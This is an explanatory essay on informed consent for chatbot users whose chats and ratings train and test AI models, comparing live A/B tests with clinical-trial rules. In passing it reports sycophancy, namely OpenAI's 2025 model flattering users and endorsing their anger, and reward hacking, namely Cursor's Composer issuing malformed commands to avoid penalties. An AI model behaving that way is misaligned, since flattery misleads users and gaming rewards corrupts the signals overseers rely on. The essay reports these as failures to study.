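# Informed Consent of Users Whose Interactions Train and Test Deployed AI

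## How people who use AI systems train and test them, and what informed consent means

Informed consent is permission from a competent person who has been told the relevant facts, understands them, is free to refuse and can later withdraw. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers usually need it before they enrol anyone in a clinical trial. Companies that make AI systems train models on users' chats and ratings, and test new versions on people who are using the product for their own purposes, usually under general terms of service. What consent companies owe these users is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what happens as a result of an ordinary session.

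### What one conversation leaves behind

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help her write a difficult letter to her brother about their mother's care. She types two paragraphs about her mother's illness, gets a draft, asks for a gentler one and presses the thumbs-up button beneath it. When she asks for a shorter version, ChatGPT shows two answers side by side and asks which she prefers. She picks one and copies it.

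OpenAI now holds a conversation, a rating and a comparison, and it may also hold data she cannot see. If the company was testing a new version that week, it may have randomly assigned her to receive it, in which case her behaviour during the session is a test result. Chatbot companies also run automated checks for misuse and record any chat that trips one in a safety log. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*.

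The simplest use of a stored conversation is as training material. A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine what text it is likely to produce next, and training changes them. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take an example of a good response to a prompt and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to write that response. Real chats are a natural source of these examples. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI first takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data, but this is not a promise to remove all of it.

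A company can also use stored chats to test a model without showing users anything. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took recent conversations, deleted the old model's answer, had an unreleased model write a new one, and searched the new answers for misbehaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations, stripped of identifying details, from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement. The resulting forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. People who left the setting on therefore contributed to safety testing as well as training.

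### From a rating to a changed model

The thumbs-up takes a longer route. No developer has a correct answer to hold up against a letter to a brother, but most people can say which of two letters they like better, and preference training relies on that ability. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, sets it out, the developer first fine-tunes the model on good examples and then collects comparisons between pairs of responses. From the comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives a number r to any response. In the usual formulation the numbers have to fit people's choices like this:

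P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

People should choose equally often between two answers with equal rewards, and should prefer an answer whose reward is higher by 1 about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read. In the last stage, the chatbot writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The woman's click therefore slightly changes how responses are scored, which will affect later answers to everybody but does not improve her letter.

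Developers have mostly paid raters for such judgements, but they now also collect them from users of their products. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes chatbot users as participants in making the next model. It notes that OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT's buttons on non-factual answers, together with other comparisons, to train the reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5. Researchers at Meta built a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's answer would receive a "Love" emoji, then trained the chatbot on that prediction alongside measures of helpfulness and safety. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports 28% more Love reactions in live tests.

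Ratings from ordinary users are a crude signal, and developers differ in how directly they rely on them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project for improving conversational characters already in public use, found that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained directly on these ratings would drift toward flattery, so the project instead has the system generate several candidate answers and uses the predicted thumbs-up as one of the scores that rank them. With either approach, users cannot know how much weight their ratings carry.

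### Retraining on live use

In both of these cases, months can pass between a rating and the model that reflects it. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has cut that interval to hours. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company uses those reactions for training. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only when the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. The average reward for a suggestion is then 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. Training the model to earn higher rewards therefore teaches it to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated.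 The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Policy gradients, the mathematics behind this method, work properly only if the reactions came from the same version of the model that the developer is adjusting. Once the weights change, the company has to put the new version in front of users to collect new reactions. In 2025 Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours for each round, while Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. By 2026 the company was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can ship an improved version as often as every five hours, after running each one through automatic evaluations.

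The gains seem real but modest. In an A/B test, programmers kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The scoring also had faults. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued a malformed command, so these commands were never penalized, and training pushed the model toward issuing one whenever it was likely to fail the task. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed commands as failures. Every programmer whose reactions help train a system like this is also using a version that the company is still adjusting.

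### A/B tests and staged releases

Other companies keep testing and training further apart. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new ChatGPT model goes through automated evaluations, hands-on trials by the company's own experts, safety tests and then an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small number of users receive the new version, and OpenAI compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with everyone else's. If the results are good, the company begins a staged release, giving the version to a growing share of users while it watches for problems. The A/B test shows which version does better, because users are assigned at random, and the staged release limits the damage if the company chose badly.

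In April 2025, neither expert testing nor an A/B test with users stopped OpenAI from releasing a model that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI relied on the users' response. The rollout took about a day, and OpenAI began to withdraw the model three days after the rollout finished. Afterwards, it said that it planned, in some cases, to add an "alpha" testing phase for users who choose to take part.

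Users can see some of these tests. When they are offered a side-by-side choice, they know they are comparing answers. Google occasionally shows similar pairs in AI Studio, its tool for developers. One ChatGPT user complained in a forum post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, of doing unpaid testing and having to delete the chat whenever the question appeared. But a company can randomly assign users to a new model without telling them.

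### Data source, test subject, bystander

The woman with the letter was a data source, because her words and clicks could change a model. If OpenAI had assigned her to a trial version, she was also a test subject, relying on a system whose behaviour the company was still learning about. As a data source she risked losing privacy or helping to build something she would rather not have, and being a test subject added the risk of bad advice.

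A user's consent to training is therefore separate from her consent to testing. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that the training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts. She can switch it off to stop OpenAI from training on her new chats, but none of the controls on that help page determines which version of the model she gets. A person may also be glad to try an experimental model but not want a company to keep her messages about her mother for training.

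Even when a user is only a source of data, one permission can cover more than she expects. If she has switched training off and then presses thumbs-up on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it. Anthropic has a similar rule for its business products and, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. A user who presses thumbs-up to praise a draft can therefore also release what she wrote about an illness elsewhere in the conversation.

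The woman is writing about the illness of her mother, who has no account and accepted no terms, yet the chat may put her mother's medical details into a training set. Her brother is also a bystander. He will open a letter that the model helped to write, and if that model encouraged his sister's anger, the anger will be directed at him. The woman cannot consent on behalf of either of them. Bystanders are more obvious on the road, where a carmaker may test driving software among pedestrians, or run it in a customer's car without letting it steer (known as shadow mode).

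### What makes consent informed

Medicine and research ethics have the most developed account of what counts as real permission. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their standard history of the subject, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) begin with five elements that most writers agree on. Someone discloses what is going to happen, and the person understands it, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents. Faden and Beauchamp accept this list as a summary of what consent rules tend to cover, but reject it as a definition of informed consent. Disclosure, for instance, is not necessary, because a surgeon who needs an operation may understand it without any explanation. By the same reasoning, an OpenAI engineer who chats with ChatGPT needs no notice about training.

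On their account, informed consent requires authorisation. A patient may go along with a doctor's plan, as a child submits to punishment from a school principal, without authorising it. A person who authorises something uses her own right to decide in order to give someone else the right to act, takes on some of the responsibility for what follows, and understands that she is doing so. Informed consent in this sense is an intentional act that authorises a professional to go ahead, performed with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. They require only substantial understanding because requiring complete understanding would make consent impossible.

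Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from effective consent, a second sense of informed consent that covers whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Either can exist without the other. They imagine a nineteen-year-old who decides, after long thought and with full information, to give a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is legally invalid. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed it did not. Clicking "I agree" beneath a chatbot's terms of service may count as effective consent, but whether the user has also authorised anything depends on what they understood and intended.

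They take it as a moral axiom that the rules should be judged by real authorisation. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more real authorisations, turns away fewer people who have truly decided, and accepts fewer signatures that express no real decision. Cost and practicality may justify looser rules, but whoever wants them carries the burden of proof. A rule that accepts every click turns away very few people who have truly decided, but it is likely to accept many clicks that express no real decision.

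Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, use the test of material information, meaning what a reasonable person needs to know to choose among the alternatives. By this test, someone using a chatbot to write to her brother doesn't need to understand the formula for the reward model, but she plausibly does need to understand that her chat may be kept for years and used to train later models, and that she may be talking to a trial version.

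Withdrawal is not among the five elements, although research ethics and the ordinary idea of consent both allow for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial medical intervention is impermissible once a capable patient refuses it, even if she repeatedly agreed to it before. This standard fits AI training poorly. Anthropic lets users turn training off later, but their data stays in models it has already trained.

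### What consent is for

The literature mainly gives two purposes for informed consent. The first is to protect people from harm, on the theory that they know and guard their own interests better than a doctor or an ambitious researcher does. The second is to respect their right to decide, whether or not they decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with both. Protection cannot explain why doctors must honour a refusal that will plainly injure the patient, or why researchers should ask before experimenting on stored tissue, when nobody's health is at stake. Respect for the right to decide has difficulty explaining why doctors may not force surgery on a patient who refuses it because he has misunderstood the facts, since his decision is hardly autonomous.

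As with stored tissue, adding one more stored chat to a training set probably poses little danger to most people, so the case for asking them has to rest on respect. McKee (2023) argues in *Human Participants in AI Research* that many people may not wish to support the development of new AI systems, and that researchers should let them choose. The field has been slow to do so even with people it recruits for studies. McKee found that only 17.5% of papers with human participants at two leading AI conferences reported obtaining consent. In live tests, the case for consent rests more on protecting users, but consent may protect them less than one would hope, since the users in OpenAI's 2025 test liked the version that the company later withdrew.

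It is also debatable whether the medical idea of informed consent applies to chatbot users at all. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term to medicine and research, and say that for contracts and leases people use a phrase like "express written consent". The answer therefore depends largely on whether a chatbot user is more like a research subject or a customer, and people have taken four positions on that question.

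People who see users as research subjects argue for clinical-trial protections, which means specific permission in advance, independent review and a right to leave. Others see users as customers and hold that routine product testing needs no special consent, because a company that may sell either of two versions may also compare them. A compromise would let companies proceed by default if they tell people plainly and make it easy to opt out. Still others argue that no form of individual consent is enough, because training and testing also affect bystanders and society, and no single user can consent for them.

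## The case for clinical-trial protections

Companies build AI systems whose effects they cannot fully predict, give them to some users, watch how those users react and use the results to decide what everyone else will get. People who want clinical-trial protections for these users compare this to testing a drug, which requires approval from an independent board and each participant's permission before the first dose. They argue that a company that wants to skip both steps must explain why a chatbot is different.

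Medicine has these protections because whoever runs a test usually gains from it, while the people who take part cannot see enough to judge the risk. Both are true of live tests, so the argument does not depend on chatbots being as dangerous as drugs. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that companies bring commercial interests into AI research, along with far more money, legal help and knowledge than any participant has. Drug companies have the same advantages, and the medical rules still apply to them.

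### How medicine came to require permission

After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Their 1947 judgment contained ten principles for experiments on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. It opens: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." It requires the person to be legally capable of consenting, free from force, fraud and deceit, and aware of the experiment's nature, length, purpose and methods. Someone in an A/B test of a chatbot usually knows none of these things about the test.

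The code put the duty on the scientist and did not assign anyone to check. The World Medical Association (WMA), an international body of doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and a 1975 revision added review by an independent committee. According to the WMA (2024), the latest revision, from October 2024, increases protection for vulnerable people, makes trials more transparent and strengthens researchers' commitment to fairness. It also replaces "subjects" in the title with "participants".

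In the United States, the rules grew out of a domestic scandal. In 1932 the Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in 600 Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, 399 of whom had the disease. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, researchers told the men that they were receiving treatment for "bad blood" and did not collect informed consent. The study lasted forty years, and researchers offered no treatment even after it was easily available, according to CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. It ended in 1972, after news articles exposed it and an advisory panel recommended stopping. The study was far graver than any chatbot test, and the parallel is only that the men thought they were patients, so they had no reason to protect themselves as research subjects.

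Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission, which published *The Belmont Report* in 1979. The commission named three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to choose subjects fairly, not merely because they are easy to reach. The justice principle is relevant to AI companies because their own users are among the easiest subjects to reach.

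The commission also distinguished research from ordinary treatment, which it called practice. Practice aims solely at the well-being of the individual patient, while research aims to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. When an activity combines the two, the commission wrote, any element of research is enough to call for review. It did not count every new procedure as research, but it thought researchers should formally study radically new ones early to find out whether they are safe and effective. A live test combines the two purposes. The woman from the previous section gets help with the letter to her brother, and the company learns whether its new version is better than the old one.

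### A new drug, phase by phase

After laboratory and animal tests, the maker of a new pill for high blood pressure sends a plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, and to an ethics review board whose members have no stake in the pill. The board checks that the researchers have reduced the risks as far as they can, that the possible benefits justify the remaining risks, and that the consent form explains both. The maker also enters the trials in a public register, which US law generally requires from phase 2 onward. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial that went badly or to choose a flattering measure of success after seeing the results.

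In phase 1, doctors give the pill to between 20 and 100 volunteers, starting with very small doses, to learn how the body handles it. In phase 2, they test it on up to several hundred patients and get the first real evidence of whether it works. About a third of the drugs that enter phase 2 go on to phase 3, in which 300 to 3,000 patients take either the new pill or an existing treatment, often for years. Every volunteer consents before joining and may leave at any time.

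Trials add participants in stages because a small group can reveal common harms while putting few people at risk. If a side effect strikes a proportion p of patients, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. So if none of 100 volunteers has the side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it strikes fewer than about 3 people in 100. If none of 3,000 has it, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000. Rarer harms may appear only after the pill goes on sale.

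Phase 3 trials assign patients to treatments at random. Doctors ordinarily owe each patient the best treatment they know of, so random assignment is acceptable only under equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which option is better. If they already knew that the new pill was worse, half of the patients would get poorer care for the sake of data.

Usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment, so they cannot notice that one group is faring badly. In many large trials, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians sees the results by group as they come in and can recommend stopping. The committee works from rules that the researchers wrote before the trial began, because checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. A statistical test with a 5% chance of a false positive at a single look has a chance of about 14%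 over five looks. The committee therefore needs much stronger evidence to recommend stopping a trial early for success than researchers need to draw a conclusion at the planned end.

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, research participants who are harmed should receive treatment and compensation. American rules generally do not require researchers to offer them, but in a study with more than minimal risk, researchers must tell volunteers whether any treatment or compensation is available.

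Governments are trying to make this process faster. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to speed up early trials, cites Australia, where regulatory approval can take as little as 21 to 28 days. The FDA has also issued draft guidance on when a single rigorous trial, with confirmatory evidence, can support approval, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*. But even Australia's process takes weeks, while a new chatbot version can reach every user in a day.

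### A new chatbot version, stage by stage

Suppose a company with about a billion users has finished training a new version of its chatbot. Automated evaluations and safety tests take the place of animal studies. Employees and hired experts then try the model, much as the first volunteers try a pill. If nothing alarming turns up, the company runs an A/B test. A test on 1% of users includes ten million people, more than 3,000 times as many as a large phase 3 trial. The company then extends the new version to 10%, 50% and finally all of its users, perhaps within a day, about as long as OpenAI took in April 2025.

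A drug that seriously injured one user in 10,000 would probably hurt nobody during its trials, because too few people would have taken it. A chatbot that caused serious harm at the same rate, for example by encouraging people to stop taking a medicine, would harm about 1,000 people in an A/B test with 10 million users and 100,000 after release to 1 billion.

The large number of users can also work in their favour. If ten million users went without a particular harm, the same arithmetic as before would put its rate below 3 in 10 million, a precision no drug trial approaches. But this only works for harms the company can recognise. Trial doctors examine their patients on a schedule and ask about side effects, whereas a chatbot company mostly sees ratings, choices and patterns of use. In 2025, those signals looked good for a model that OpenAI then had to withdraw because it flattered users.

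| Safeguard | New drug | New chatbot version |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the test | Present: an independent board and the FDA | Partly present: the company's own tests and experts |
| Consent | Present: specific to the trial | Missing, unless users volunteer for an early version |
| Phased exposure | Present: tens, then hundreds, then thousands | Partly present: the first step with ordinary users may include millions |
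| Equipoise | Present: the board can reject an unfair comparison | Partly present: the company is often unsure which version is better, but nobody checks |
| Independent safety monitoring | Present in many large trials | Missing: the company watches its own results |
| Stopping rules | Present: researchers write them in advance | Partly present: withdrawal is quick, but the criteria are not public |
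| Trial registration | Present, generally from phase 2 | Missing |
| Care for the injured | Partly present: expected under Helsinki, optional in the US | Missing: users can complain or sue |

A chatbot company can replace a bad version for everyone within hours, whereas a drug company cannot take back a pill that a patient has swallowed. Replacing the version cannot undo advice that users have already followed, but being able to do it quickly is a safeguard that weakens the case for long trials before each release.

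Most of what is missing is oversight from outside the company. Where a safeguard partly exists, the company applies it to itself and can relax it when a competitor releases something new. An independent committee might also have approved OpenAI's flattering model despite the expert testers' unease, but it would have had no stake in launching it.

The comparison with clinical trials is weaker for people who only supply data. They receive no treatment, and equipoise and stopping rules don't apply to a stored conversation. A closer medical parallel is research on old patient records, where the issues are permission, privacy and whether anyone reviews the project.

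### Why American research rules usually stop short of companies

The main American rule for research on people is the Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991 and whose latest revision took effect in 2018. Most AI companies fall outside it because of its definitions and its link to the federal government.

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains and uses information through an intervention or interaction, or uses identifiable private information. Interventions include manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, which plausibly covers random assignment to a new chatbot version. A user in such a test could therefore count as a human subject if the test counted as research.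 A company can answer that it is only choosing between two versions of its own product, and that the result will not generalise to anything else.

It is unclear how strong that answer is. The agencies did not define "generalizable knowledge" when they revised the Common Rule, according to Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College's guidance for its own review board, which advises each institution to write its own definition. Most companies never have to settle the point, because the rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and a company testing a chatbot with its own money usually falls outside it. Agency heads may extend the rule to more of the research that their agencies fund or regulate, but general chatbots mostly fall outside that too. States can go further. Maryland applies the federal standards to research on people whoever pays for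 it, though a test there still has to count as research.

Drug companies cannot avoid oversight by funding trials privately, because the FDA has separate regulations that cover those trials. The agency proposed bringing the two sets of rules closer together in *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022), but they still define research differently. According to Marshall University, FDA rules define it as any experiment that involves a "test article", such as a drug or medical device, and one or more human subjects. That definition does not mention generalizable knowledge. A company that tested a chatbot as a treatment for depression could therefore need a review board's approval and patients' consent. If it offered much the same software as a general assistant, and depressed people confided in it, the company would probably need neither.

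Training use escapes these protections even more easily. At a 2024 workshop of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the Common Rule within HHS, the research integrity director Iris Jenkins described investigators training an algorithm to predict how much people eat in front of the television. If they use existing data without names, they may argue that they are only training an algorithm and that no human subjects are involved. Jenkins concluded that many AI projects do not readily fit the definition of human subjects research, and that many that do may qualify for an exemption. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) also records a warning from Benjamin Silverman, who chairs a hospital review board, that AI can now reidentify people from data stripped of identifiers. Silverman added that consent for very large datasets is difficult if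 not impossible to obtain, and that requiring it could make the data less representative and the algorithms more biased.

Federal policy is moving away from wider coverage. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would expand exemptions for some low-risk research. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reported on September 20 that HHS was still working on the proposal. The rule's narrow reach limits what the law requires, but companies may owe their users more. The rule was written to set conditions for research connected to the government, and in 1991 few private companies could experiment on millions of people at once.

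### Experiments without anyone to weigh the harm

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University, argues that the lack of institutional oversight matters more than the lack of signed consent. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Taylor describes generative AI as an extreme case of experimentation in the name of innovation, with no formal mechanism for considering potential harms. Software companies used to sell finished releases, but they now often treat their products as permanently in "beta", or on trial, so their business depends on observing people's use in real time. Taylor sees the same pattern in biometric and payment trials in refugee camps, and in housing projects where families live rent-free in exchange for being subjects in a marketing experiment.

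Most of the harms Taylor lists affect people other than the user. Students cheat with ChatGPT, lawyers file briefs that cite invented cases, and it becomes harder for the public to agree on what is true. Taylor complains that current regulation leaves much of the responsibility for safety with individuals, who are the subjects of the experiment, and wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to include data-driven testing whose effects spread beyond a single visible group. These harms are a stronger argument for prior review and monitoring than for consent forms, because non-users, such as a judge who receives a brief with false citations, would never see the form. Companies do run safety tests before release, so it is too strong to say that nobody considers harm. But Taylor's complaint still applies to those tests to the extent that the company designs them, judges the results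 and can overrule its own staff.

Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research, reaches a similar conclusion on human rights grounds. In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (2024), Gray writes that many popular AI tools involve social experiments on people who have not agreed to take part, and recalls the outrage over a 2014 study that manipulated the feeds of nearly 700,000 Facebook users. In Gray's view, researchers have treated removing names as their main and perhaps only duty, and they do it badly. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million searches from more than 650,000 users, with names replaced by numbers. Within a few days, two reporters traced one woman in Georgia from her searches.

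Gray would start from the Belmont principles and add to them, because the commission wrote them for researchers working with individual participants, and an AI model also affects the groups it represents. In Gray's view, people who contribute data should at least give informed consent, and they might also help plan the research or own a share of the results. Gray's example of good practice is ASL Citizen, a collection of about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language. The signers who made the videos gave informed consent and could withdraw their data at any time. Other signers worked on the project as researchers, and the dataset can support dictionaries and other tools that signers want.

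ASL Citizen shows that AI researchers can meet all of these demands when they recruit contributors for a defined project. It is less clear that a company could meet them with people who came to its website for help with something else. Gray's protocol therefore works best as a standard for building datasets. For live tests, it offers aims, such as giving the affected community a say, but few procedures that a company could follow on the day of a release.

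### Where the comparison strains

Critics can object that a product test is not research, because the company wants to know whether version B works better than version A, not to discover anything about people in general. Supporters of trial protections can fairly reply that a drug company also wants to know whether its own product works, and the FDA still regulates its trials. Some AI companies also publish what they learn. Meta's researchers reported how training on emoji reactions changed users' responses, and OpenAI published its method for forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations. If protections applied only to published tests, a company could escape its duties by keeping its results secret, even though the people in the test would face the same risk.

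Still, the Common Rule's phrase about general knowledge usefully limits what counts as research. Without some such limit, a café that tries two menus would count as experimenting on its customers. The FDA limits its rules by type of product, and the products it lists can do serious harm to the body. Supporters who drop the requirement of general knowledge therefore need their own list, and have to show that chatbots belong on it. Their case then depends on how much harm chatbots can do rather than on the meaning of "research".

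The case for consent holds even though people use chatbots for their own purposes. A phase 1 volunteer takes a risk mainly for the benefit of others, while a user who wants a letter written gets one. But many patients join later trials because they hope the new treatment will help them, and they still have to consent. The Belmont Report states that subjects who can expect some direct benefit should still understand the range of risk and that taking part is voluntary. It also suggests that a volunteer may want to know more than an ordinary patient, because the procedure is not necessary for the volunteer's care. The same applies to the chatbot user, who needs a working chatbot but not the experimental one.

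The analogy to clinical trials is also weaker because the user comes to the service for her own purposes. A patient in a trial usually accepts extra blood tests, visits or uncertainty in order to produce data. A user in an A/B test may give up only the older version, which nobody promised her. Supporters can answer that a person who relies on a service has an interest in knowing when it has changed, especially if she is asking about her mother's illness. That interest supports telling her about the change more strongly than it supports making the company get her signed consent first.

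The hardest objection is that most changes to a chatbot are small, such as a new layout or a slightly shorter answer, and a board that had to approve each one would waste its time and delay improvements. Medicine already adjusts for this. Low-risk studies can qualify for exemptions, and review boards can sometimes waive consent. The central threshold is minimal risk, which the Common Rule defines as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, sorts its software in a comparable way. Michael Pencina, its chief data scientist, told the OHRP workshop that Duke registers all algorithms that could affect patient care. A committee then gives the most attention to those derived from data and the least to those that follow the standard of care, because it lacks the resources to examine all of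 them equally.

Supporters of clinical-trial protections can concede that most changes need no review and ask for it only when a change might do real harm, but it is hard to tell which changes those are. The OpenAI model that flattered users was an update to one already in use, and anyone who sorted updates by apparent importance might well have let it skip review.

The definition of minimal risk is also a problem because it compares a study's risks with those of daily life, which for many people now includes chatbots. If an ordinary chatbot sometimes flatters its users or gives them bad medical advice, a test version that does so equally often exposes them to no more risk than they already face. On that reading, almost any live test of an already popular product would count as minimal risk. Supporters of clinical-trial protections have to argue for a different baseline, such as the risks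 a person would face without the product, and medicine offers them little help in choosing it.

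## The case that routine product testing needs no special consent

Companies change their products all the time and are rarely expected to ask users first. A chatbot company may release a new version to all its users because an executive likes it, with no consent form or ethics review board. People who see users as customers ask why the company should need special permission to give the new version to only some users and compare it with the old one. They judge a live test against what the company would otherwise do, which is often to release the new version to everyone untested.

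### The A/B illusion

The best-known form of this argument is the bioethicist Michelle Meyer's *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). Businesses, lawmakers and doctors constantly introduce new practices, but governments require advance evidence of safety for only a few, such as new drugs. Meyer argues that responsible innovators should continually test the rest. She thinks people who find a randomised comparison more suspicious than releasing one untested option to everybody are making a moral mistake, which she calls the "A/B illusion".

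Meyer (2018), in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, imagines a chief executive who worries that some employees save too little in the company's retirement plan. She could add a line to each employee's yearly letter about how much colleagues of a similar age are saving. She may send the new letter to everyone on a hunch, or keep the old one, and nobody would insist that employees consent to either. But if savings then rise, she will not know whether the letter was the cause. She could find out by sending each version to a random half of the staff. Explaining the test in advance would spoil the result, because employees who knew about it might save differently.

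Meyer sets out the argument in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*. Suppose that a company could acceptably give everyone A or give everyone B, that neither is objectively better, that people do not prefer one to the other, and that treating people differently for a while is acceptable. Then assigning people to A or B at random imposes nothing unacceptable on anyone, and it shows what the two options do. Survey experiments by Meyer and colleagues found that many people resist this conclusion, but it is hard to escape once one grants the premises.

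Random assignment takes a choice away from the user, but Meyer argues that this normally matters only if the user had a right to make that choice outside the experiment. A patient in a trial comparing two drugs has such a right, since her doctor may not give her either one without her permission. A chatbot user usually has no say over which update of the default model answers her, so the test takes little from her.

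Separate consent for each test would also be unworkable. By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a user of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was in about fifteen tests on any given day.

Companies that do not test usually rely on their leaders' instincts, which are often wrong. Greg Linden, an early Amazon engineer, wanted to recommend extra items based on what customers already had in their baskets. A senior vice president opposed the idea because it might distract people from paying, but Linden tested it anyway, and it won by a wide margin. However, a test improves on intuition only if it measures what matters. At OpenAI in 2025, A/B test results for a model looked good even though some expert testers had correctly sensed that it was off.

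### What a test on 1% of users saves

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and a planned change would seriously harm 1 in 1,000 of the people who receive it, perhaps by encouraging them to skip a medicine. Releasing the change untested would harm about 10,000 people. Testing it first on 1% of users, or 100,000 people, would harm about 100. If the company noticed the harm and dropped the change, the test would have spared about 9,900 people. Before anyone was chosen for the test, each user's risk would then be 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 without the test. A rule that required consent for the test but not for the release would push the company toward releasing the change untested, which is more dangerous.

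This comparison assumes that the company would otherwise have released the change. If the old version was safe, the company could have kept it and harmed nobody, so the test harms 100 people to find out whether the change is any good. The test can still be justified. Suppose the company thinks the change is equally likely to harm 1 user in 1,000 or to prevent the same amount of existing harm. Releasing it untested is as likely to help 10,000 people as to harm them, for an average gain of zero. Testing it first harms 100 people in the bad case and leads to a release that helps 10,000 in the good case, for an average gain of 4,950. But if the company's experts already suspect that the change is harmful, A and B are no longer equally acceptable, and Meyer's argument does not apply.

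The benefit of the test also disappears if the company does not measure the harm. If the test harms about 100 people but the ratings look fine, the company releases the change and harms another 9,900.

| The change | Keep the old version | Release untested | Test on 1%, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms 1 in 1,000, and the test shows it | No change | 10,000 more harmed | 100 more harmed |
| Harms 1 in 1,000, and the test misses it | No change | 10,000 more harmed | 10,000 more harmed |
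| Prevents harm to 1 in 1,000, and the test shows it | No change | 10,000 fewer harmed | 10,000 fewer harmed |

A company may also measure the right harm and still fail to detect it. Suppose 2% of users already report a problem of the same kind. The company would then expect about 2,000 reports from its 100,000 test users, with a standard deviation of 44, and the change would add 100. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the company would miss this increase about four times in ten. If d is the chance of detecting the harm, the expected number of people harmed is 100 + 9,900 × (1 − d), or roughly 4,000 when d is 0.6. That is fewer than an untested release would harm, but far more than the 100 harmed if the test always detected the problem.

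Finally, the test may serve only to raise revenue. Meyer describes how Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars, wondered whether gamblers would notice if slot machines kept 7% of the money they put in instead of 5%. Loveman calculated that a gambler would need about forty hours of play to be confident of the difference. Caesars put both kinds of machine on the casino floor, gamblers used them equally often, and the 7% machines made 40% more gross profit. The company then moved all its machines to 7%.

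A successful test of this kind leaves customers worse off. If a chatbot company found that a more flattering version sold more subscriptions, it would give that version to everybody, so the harm to people in the test would not protect anyone else. Meyer does not conclude that the casino's experiment was wrong. If a casino may ethically keep 7%, learning from an experiment that customers will tolerate this does not make the practice unethical, so criticism should be aimed at the practice rather than the experiment. This argument is weaker when the company would never have adopted the practice without evidence that it was profitable.

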